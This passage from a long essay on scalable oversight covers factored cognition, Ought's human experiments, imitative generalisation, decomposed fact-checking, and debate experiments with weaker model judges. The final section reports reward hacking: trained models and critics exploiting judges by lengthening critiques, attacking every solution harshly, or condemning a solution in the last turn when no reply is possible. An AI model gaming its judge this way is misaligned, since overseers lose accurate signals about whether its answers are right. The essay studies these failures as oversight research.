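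Harth also gives a simple model of the difference. Suppose a claim has 10,000 possible explanations, only one of which is easy to verify, and a person has time to look at 100 of them at random. The person has a 1% chance of finding the easy one, while a debater who already knows it can present it. In principle, HCH could give different copies of the person different explanations to look at, but Harth excludes such brute force because he doubts that a real model could imitate it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagrees because a tree with two subquestions per person would contain about 10³⁰ people after 99 levels of splitting, and brute force looks much more feasible at that size.

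Harth's main worry is that we find good questions by answering earlier ones. In his model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed proportion. If each answer added 10%, 20 answers would multiply understanding by about 7, and 200 would multiply it by about 190 million. Someone in the tree with only an hour has to stop early, while someone with a hundred years to think would keep improving their questions.

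The first person could write down their progress and let a fresh copy continue, but they would have to put everything they had learned into the note, including half-formed ideas about what to try next. Researchers have tested how well people pass on their progress this way.

### Programming in relay

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment they ran with input from Ought between September and November 2018. Players worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem, then passed their notes and code to someone new to it. A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes.

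The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end. The mistake was hard to find in ten minutes because a volunteer first had to understand a large program.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document and needing the whole turn to read it. This player made the most progress when the notes set out a clear next step. On one problem, for instance, the team needed a fast test for whether a number was prime, which a newcomer could write without understanding the rest.

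This is weak evidence that people can't factor problems. The volunteers worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many of the problems got no more time than one person might have needed. The experiment had no proper comparison with people working alone, and the players had little practice. The relay also didn't test separability, since each player could see everything the others had written. Ought's later experiments used software called Mosaic, in which each person worked on one node of a tree without seeing the other nodes.

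### Judging arguments one step at a time

In 2019, Ought switched from having people break down tasks to having them break down the evaluation of experts' work. Ought (2020) reports a test of stepwise checking with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

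The judges never saw the review. Each saw a single step and said how likely the claim was, given the subclaims or quotations under it. At least four people judged every step, and one weak step was enough to reject the whole argument. The table shows how many claims each kind of argument got through:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
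| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

So judges who each saw only one step could tell some good arguments from bad ones. But Ought chose the rule for combining the judgements separately for each row, after seeing the data. The extremely strict rule in the last row rejected a claim if, roughly, any judge rated any step below 23%. With a looser rule, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, and the results don't show that subclaims helped.

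The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made the claim look likely. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom had finished college, but no short quotation made that clear because the clues were scattered across the review. The quotations therefore didn't screen off the rest of the text.

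Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A review could make it obvious that the critic liked a film without saying so in any one sentence. One paragraph described a series of small humiliations in the heroine's life, and only the paragraph as a whole was favourable. A holist would expect this, but it doesn't show that the judge needs the whole review, because someone who has read the paragraph can report that it is favourable. The experiment's rules made this harder than necessary, because the second expert could only quote and couldn't say in their own words what was missing.

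Ought planned to try deeper trees and much longer texts. It later turned to language models and built a tool for splitting up questions about randomised trials, such as whether a trial used a placebo. The research group EleutherAI tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, on nested arithmetic problems. With one level of nesting, working in steps gave the right answer 66% of the time, compared with 15% for answering directly. With three levels, the figures were 17% and 2%. Splitting helped at every depth, but the answer depended on getting every step right.

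### Companies as evidence

In 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that we already know people are bad at factoring problems, because companies try to do it every day. He called his essay a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, and a lawyer knows the law but not the business. Wentworth expects the two together to write a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert. He thinks the same is true of designers who can't program and the programmers who work for them. Companies could make a lot of money by solving this problem, so he concludes that they would have found a good general solution if one existed.

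The main reply is that companies are a poor model for HCH. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, pointed out that economists trace most of the inefficiency in organisations to people's differing interests, which copies working on the same task wouldn't have. Shah added that developers would have to work out how to cooperate well only once, because every copy could use the same method, while a company has to teach its methods to each new employee. Christiano and colleagues had also argued that human organisations often do much better than individuals, despite these problems.

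Wentworth answered that coordination had been difficult even at the start-ups where he had worked, which had about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing. He accepted Shah's point about reusing a method, but thought anyone relying on it should test it. He also worried that a very large tree would favour persuasive messages over true ones, because people at every level choose what to pass up, and that this could happen even if everybody was honest.

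In the same discussion, somebody described a shared house during the pandemic whose members spent hours a week negotiating what was safe. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they estimated the risk and paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. The arguments largely stopped. Nobody had been cheating, which supports Wentworth's view that sharing goals isn't enough. But the example shows what can make factoring work, since the others needed to know only one number about someone's evening out.

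Wentworth seems right that people often can't divide an unfamiliar problem well, but his examples don't show that such a problem can't be divided. Axiom's AI agents successfully divided an enormous task when they formalised the classification of finite simple groups. They had an advantage that the owner and the lawyer lack, because a formal theorem specifies exactly what others may rely on. With a contract, the owner may not know which details of the business matter until the lawyer has drafted a clause that gets one of them wrong.

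### The colleague who has left the room

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety, makes a related objection. He thinks of knowledge as a huge number of small routines that mostly stay inactive until something relevant comes up. A programmer can get by with the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac, because when a file path comes up, they remember that paths are an exception. Similarly, you may say nothing in a meeting for an hour, then speak up when somebody proposes an idea that you tried last week without success. In factored cognition, he says, you present your report and leave, so you aren't there to object.

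This is Fodor's isotropy in practice, since any finding might become relevant to any later question. Byrnes recalls engineering projects in which the best solution to a laser problem was to change the algorithm, and no one would have found it if the laser specialist had known only about lasers.

One remedy is to have other copies take the colleagues' place. Whenever a copy finishes a report, the person could ask other copies to compare it with each earlier report and look for conflicts. For 1,000 reports this means about 500,000 comparisons, which is too many for a company but perhaps not for cheap AI systems. This would catch the conflict between the two passenger forecasts. It could miss a conflict that appears only when three reports are read together, and checking every set of three would take about 166 million comparisons. Harth, who reached a similar conclusion in a different way, thinks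 the problem is real but may have a solution.

### Skills that nobody can spell out

Shah has mentioned the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as one of the hard cases for factored cognition, because Ramanujan could hear a difficult problem and know at once that the answer was a continued fraction, apparently without answering smaller questions first.

Harth replies that intuition isn't a special way of thinking. We can't see how we catch a ball or how we know that 8 times 5 is 40. We say "intuition" only when we can't explain the result afterwards. A tree can use any ability its members already have, whether or not they can explain it, so a tree of Ramanujans would be very good at continued fractions.

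On Harth's view, the main difficulty is acquiring new abilities of this kind. People usually get them from thousands of examples, but a person in the tree has perhaps an hour. A model that learns from the tree may develop intuitions, but only from the tree's answers. A rival system trained directly on the examples could learn things that no tree of beginners would discover.

### Imitative generalisation

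Christiano proposed *learning the prior* as a way to bring such knowledge into the tree. Beth Barnes later explained a simplified version, which she called *imitative generalisation*. In her example, the task is to recognise dog breeds. The developers have a large set of photographs labelled by breed and another set without labels. Their human helpers have never learned the breeds. Every husky in the first set happens to be standing on snow, but some in the second are on grass.

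A network that learned directly from the first set might use the rule "lots of white in the bottom half means husky", which works until it meets a husky on grass. Imitative generalisation looks for a written explanation, z, that a person could use to name the breeds. It gives each candidate the score

log P(z) + the sum, over all marked photos, of log P(correct breed given the photo and z)

The first term is how plausible people find the explanation before looking at the photos. The second is how well someone who trusted the explanation would do at naming the dogs. The steps are:

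1. People rate a sample of explanations for plausibility, and use them to guess the breeds in a sample of photos.
2. Models learn to predict these ratings and guesses, because there are too many for people to make themselves.
3. A search finds the explanation with the highest score.
4. People use the winning explanation to name the dogs in some of the unmarked photos, and a model learns to imitate them on the rest.

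The rule about white pixels and the description "a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" do equally well on the marked photos. The description is chosen because people find it much more plausible. In the last step, the model learns from a random sample of the photos it will have to label. The generalization from snow to grass therefore comes from human judgement, not from an accident of how the network learned.

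Plausibility can break a tie, but a small difference in fit across many photos easily outweighs it. Suppose the rule about white pixels gives the correct breed a probability of 96% on each of 1,000 photos and the description gives it 95%. The photos favour the rule by about 35,000 to 1, so people would have to find the description more than 35,000 times as plausible to prefer it overall. A longer explanation that describes the dog and adds that the photographers liked snow might do better than both.

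The method handles one kind of holism neatly. The evidence for the explanation is spread over the whole collection, but nobody has to look at more than one photo at a time. If the photos are independent given the explanation, adding up the separate scores loses no information.

For harder subjects, the explanation might have to be as long as a library. Christiano suggested having people judge it with the help of amplification or debate, which would show them only the relevant parts. Barnes also considers replacing the text with a neural network whose parts carry labels, such as "this neuron responds to dog ears". A snow detector mislabelled as a husky detector would still fit the marked photos, but a person could see that it didn't use ears or fur and reject the label. Christiano later became less optimistic about compressing everything into a more manageable form, and thought the explanation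 would have to look quite similar to the network itself.

A commenter on Barnes's post raised a more basic objection. A long explanation contains many claims, and nobody knows how to work out their joint prior. It can't be done piece by piece, because the claims may interact in complicated ways. Suppose the explanation says that huskies are heavier than collies, collies are heavier than greyhounds, and greyhounds are heavier than huskies. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't be, so someone who checked them one or two at a time would find nothing wrong.

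This restates holism as a problem about priors. Even if every claim has its own definite probability, those probabilities don't determine the probability of the whole. The chain rule breaks the calculation into steps, multiplying the probability of the first claim by that of the second given the first, and so on. But the last step requires the probability of one claim given all the others, so the judge needs to know about the whole library.

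Barnes replied that people would only have to say whether a small change made the explanation more or less plausible, not calculate the prior, and that they could use amplification to help. She wasn't sure how big an obstacle this would be in practice. Her suggestion should work if each claim interacts with only a few others, like an entry in a crossword, because the judge could look at those and ignore the rest. If a change on one page could matter on any other page, the judge would first have to find out where, and Byrnes's objection would apply again.

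## Experiments on language models that check answers in pieces

Ought used human participants to test whether someone who sees only one step can judge that step. Most newer experiments use language models as judges because they can grade thousands of answers quickly. The tasks come mainly from fact-checking, mathematics and programming, where researchers know the right verdicts and can count how often each method reaches them.

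### Splitting a text into single facts

A long text by a language model may be mostly right but wrong in a few places, so one verdict on the whole isn't very informative. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a measure in which a program splits the text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against a source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports, so a text with 18 of its 20 facts supported scores 90%.

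*OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the measure: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact, every fact is equally important, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. These assumptions are reasonable for dates of birth in an encyclopedia, but they would not have been for the intelligence on Iraq, where many reports overlapped and some of the evidence conflicted.

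The score also ignores omissions. The statement that dexamethasone lowered mortality among hospital patients with Covid-19 would count as fully supported, even though it leaves out that patients who needed no oxygen didn't benefit.

Splitting can also help a checker judge a single complicated claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a model that judges a three-part claim as a whole can overlook a false part because the evidence strongly supports the other two. If the model judges each part separately and rejects the claim when any part is false, it can catch the error. But under this rule, a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of true statements would reject 14% of true three-part claims, if its mistakes were independent.

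The results are mixed. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four parts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy. It helped some smaller specialised checkers and hurt others, and it multiplied the cost by the number of parts. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims made models worse at checking claims about numbers, mainly because some subquestions were about side issues and the models' reasoning drifted towards those. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) describes a trade-off between the accuracy gained from smaller claims and the errors that splitting introduces.

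*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a more specific explanation, that the effect of splitting a claim depends on the evidence supplied with each part. On PHEMEPlus, a collection of rumours, splitting raised F1 by 0.06 when each part came with its own evidence. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a checker accepts false claims and when it rejects true ones. The gain almost disappeared when every part came with the same evidence as the whole claim. On another dataset, where the subclaims were noisy and had no evidence of their own, splitting lowered F1 by 0.07.

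Asking a smaller question doesn't help much if the judge still has to search all the same evidence for the answer. This is less of a problem in debate and in Ought's test with film reviews, where someone else finds the evidence for each step.

### True statements in a misleading order

A text can mislead even if every fact in it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a story about Amy, whose partner Mike was violent towards her. She later left him and went out with John. A summary that first mentions that she went out with John makes this look like the cause of the violence.

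MontageLie is a test built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a fluent text that presented the events as happening in the shuffled order. The share of event pairs in the wrong order ranged from 80–90% in the easiest of these lies to detect to 5–15% in the hardest.

The table shows how often each method scored an accurate summary higher than a misleading one, so 50% is no better than guessing. All three methods used GPT-4o mini.

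| Method | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, one fact at a time | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| The model reads the whole text | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| DoveScore, which checks facts and their order | 69% | 58% | 65% |

Even with a perfect fact-checker, FActScore would give the accurate summary and the misleading one the same score, because both contain the same events and the checker would approve every fact in each. This is a failure of separability. The checker can judge each fact correctly on its own, but its verdicts leave out the order of events, which readers use to work out what caused what.

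A judge can still check the order in small pieces by asking which of two events came first. Ten events make 45 pairs, and if 10% of those are the wrong way round, a judge who asks about every pair will find four or five errors. Spot checking works badly here, since a judge who picks three pairs at random would find no errors about 73% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues' DoveScore uses this idea. It separates events from facts that have no place in the sequence, such as how many hearts an octopus has. A model then sorts the correct events twice, once as they happened in the source and once as the text presents them. DoveScore multiplies the share of events that are correct by the share of event pairs in the same order in both lists. The final score is a weighted average of this product and the score for the other facts.

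It did only slightly better than reading the whole text, and slightly worse on the hardest lies. Part of the reason may be how the score is calculated. If 10% of the pairs are reversed, the score for events falls by 10%, which is the same penalty an accurate summary would get if the checker wrongly rejected one event in ten. Zheng and colleagues also call the sorting step critical and say it needs more research. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and newer models would probably be much better at reading whole texts or sorting events, but they couldn't fix a method that doesn't check the order of events.

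### Judging a solution and finding its error

Mathematical solutions come in steps, so a grader can rate each step or the solution as a whole. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two approaches in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained one grader on whether final answers were right and the other on people's ratings of individual steps. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the researchers took the one each grader rated highest. The step grader's top solution had the right answer for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the other grader. The graders were trained on different sets of solutions, so the comparison wasn't completely even.

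The step grader rated a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, which treats the solution as a chain. But its input also included the problem and all the earlier steps, so the result is clearer evidence for detailed feedback than for checking each step separately.

A judge can also reject a bad solution without knowing what is wrong with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected long solutions to hard questions, with experts' notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. Models had to say whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, identify the error. The table gives the best model's results on some of the datasets:

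| Dataset | Recognised flawed solutions (F1) | Identified the error | Comparison for identifying the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Advanced science questions | 0.80 | 69% | 79% (a model that also saw the correct solution) |
| Mathematics questions | 0.87 | 87% | 91% (a model that also saw the correct solution) |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60% (human experts) |
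| Arguments with the right verdict on a program but faulty reasons | – | 40% | 26% (human experts) |

The F1 scores and the percentages are on different scales, so the difference between them means little. Comparing the models is more informative. On the science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at identifying the flaw. A developer who tested only recognition would have missed this. Identifying the flaw matters more in doubly-efficient debate, where Bob has to point to the bad step.

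The science questions also show that it can be hard to say where an error is. OpenAI's o3 received both the correct solution and the flawed one, but its account of the first error still differed from the experts' in about a fifth of cases. Some of these differences may not be mistakes, because if a solution makes an odd assumption on line 3 and draws a false conclusion from it on line 5, either line could count as the first error. The grader, another language model that compared each description with the expert's, may also have made mistakes.

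The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who wants to check reasoning. It covers arguments that reach the right conclusion through flawed reasoning, such as correctly saying that a program is broken but blaming the wrong part of it. Both models and people often overlooked such flaws, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to find when an argument's conclusion is wrong. But the experts agreed with each other so rarely that the task may be ambiguous. If the pattern is real, it is a reason to show judges one step at a time, as Ought did, because a judge who doesn't know whether a step leads to the right conclusion can't excuse the step for doing so.

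The strongest models in this test date from 2025, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

### One critique for a weaker judge

In many early experiments on debate, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. Debate might help there simply because the debaters quote the passage. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge instead saw everything but was a weaker model than the debaters.

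In their version, a *proposer* solves a problem and a *critic*, the same model in another role, says whether it agrees and why. They then exchange rebuttals, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The main comparison is with *consultancy*, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added more than 700 mathematics problems.

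They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. This measure penalises a judge who accepts every solution. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, that judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | With one critique | Full debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.766 |
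| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.615 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.535 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 | 0.682 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.541 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.777 |
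| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.741 |

The rebuttals added almost nothing. Full debate was never more than 0.02 better than a single critique, and sometimes it was worse.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helped in the five of eight cases where it beat consultancy, in which the judge hears the proposer defend its solution. But this comparison can overstate debate's benefit, because consultancy sometimes lowers the judge's score. With the gpt-oss models in mathematics, consultancy lowered the score from 0.750 to 0.682, and debate only returned it to its starting level. Compared with showing the judge the solution alone, adding one critique made a large difference in four cases.

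Where debate helped in the original experiments, it mainly reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This makes sense for programs, because a critic can name one input on which a program fails and the judge needs to check only that input to reject it, whereas no single input could show that the program works. The judge spot-checks with the critic's guidance, much as in the debate about prime numbers.

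It is less clear whether the judges actually checked the solutions. In the two original cases where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges also seemed to stop doing their own checking. In a sample of correct verdicts, the smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

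The more successful judges did their own checking in at least 78% of the verdicts examined, but they also depended heavily on the critic. The judge from the stronger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of this gap is because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues say the judges were probably often just rubber-stamping the critic's opinion.

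In the successful cases, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critic's own. A judge that always copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The experiment therefore shows that a second opinion from a strong model is useful, but not that a weak judge can evaluate the reasons behind it. A judge that can't evaluate those reasons offers little protection if the critic might be dishonest.

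A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this wasn't really debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer. He also worried that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject about equally often. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates weren't adversarial, but replied that balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions, also rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in the five successful cases. That is a good answer to the worry about macro-F1, but an adversarial critic could still behave very differently.

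Very weak judges may do better without debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models tried to settle their disagreement step by step, and the judge saw how they reached a consensus. The weakest of three judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while the two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from one pair of models. A consensus also does not protect against an error that both models share.

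People may judge debates better than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference stated in its title, although some of the AI judges were nearly as capable as the debaters, so debate may have had little to add. Debaters in such experiments usually argue freely, whereas those in the later human debates at OpenAI followed one branch down to a small claim. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the free format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

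### Training against the judge

All these experiments used existing models without training them further. But debate is meant to be a training method, and over thousands of attempts, a model in training can learn to earn rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. This is called *reward hacking*.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They compared three kinds of training:

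- The model, as Alice, writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct.
- The model also plays Bob, who criticises the solution before the judge decides. Alice's reward is the share of eight judge votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest.
- An answer key replaces the judge.

With the judge alone, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even though the judge kept giving her higher rewards. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that, and the judge's ability to recognise correct answers held roughly steady. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the answer key.

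The higher peak is a small gain. The stability matters more, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. But the stability may be overstated. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only about half of each batch on Alice's solutions, so debate had less opportunity to go wrong in the same number of steps.

Bob could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit, set between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. But the limit also stopped Bob from explaining complicated objections, and a short critique is least adequate where an argument depends on the way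 many pieces of evidence fit together.

In an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, a critic learned to exploit the judge. It attacked every solution in harsh language, whether or not the solution was correct. In longer debates, it first agreed with the solution and then condemned it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

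Even so, the proposer's solutions kept getting better. This is possible because training depends on differences in reward. A judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones makes terrible decisions, but it still rewards correct solutions twice as often as wrong ones. Such a judge could be good enough for a developer who wants only a better proposer, but not for someone who needs to know whether a particular answer is right.

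Kenton and colleagues also found that an even weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but letting Alice give a rebuttal compensated for this. Rebuttals made no difference to Elasky's judges, so they may be useful mainly when training has taught the critic to mislead.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, worries that models will learn to be compelling faster than they learn to be accurate on questions that are hard to verify. Its researchers imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the ones the judge preferred. According to Kenton and colleagues, a round of criticism improved accuracy in that experiment, but also optimising the critic added little. If that holds up in real training, the benefit comes mostly from having a critic rather than from the competition that debate theory relies on.

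### The evidence these tasks leave out

Researchers can score these experiments only because they know the answers. Most of the tasks have a short solution, such as a number or a program, and one clear mistake is usually enough to refute it. These tasks are more like proofs than like the question of whether Iraq had biological weapons. In the study of human and AI judges, too, the difficulty came from specialised subject matter rather than long chains of reasoning.

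Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will also help with messier questions, for example by pointing out a hidden causal assumption in a research proposal, but they haven't tested this. Guan and Hou trained models to debate long passages, but the models didn't learn to debate well enough to show whether debate works. MontageLie at least depends on how facts fit together, though its source texts settle the order of events beyond dispute.

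No judge in these experiments has to combine a large body of conflicting evidence whose parts share hidden sources of error. A test of this could use reports of, say, thirty invented studies of a drug that doesn't work. Most would favour the drug because they used the same faulty method of diagnosis, and a few with a better method would find no effect. Judges in one group would each read a single report and pass on only a verdict. Those in a second group would do the same but add a short description of the study's methods, and those in a third would read all thirty reports. If final answers based on the second group's notes were as good as the third group's, a short description of methods would have been enough for the studies to be judged separately. If the third group did much better, the next step would be to find out what its judges had noticed that the notes left out.
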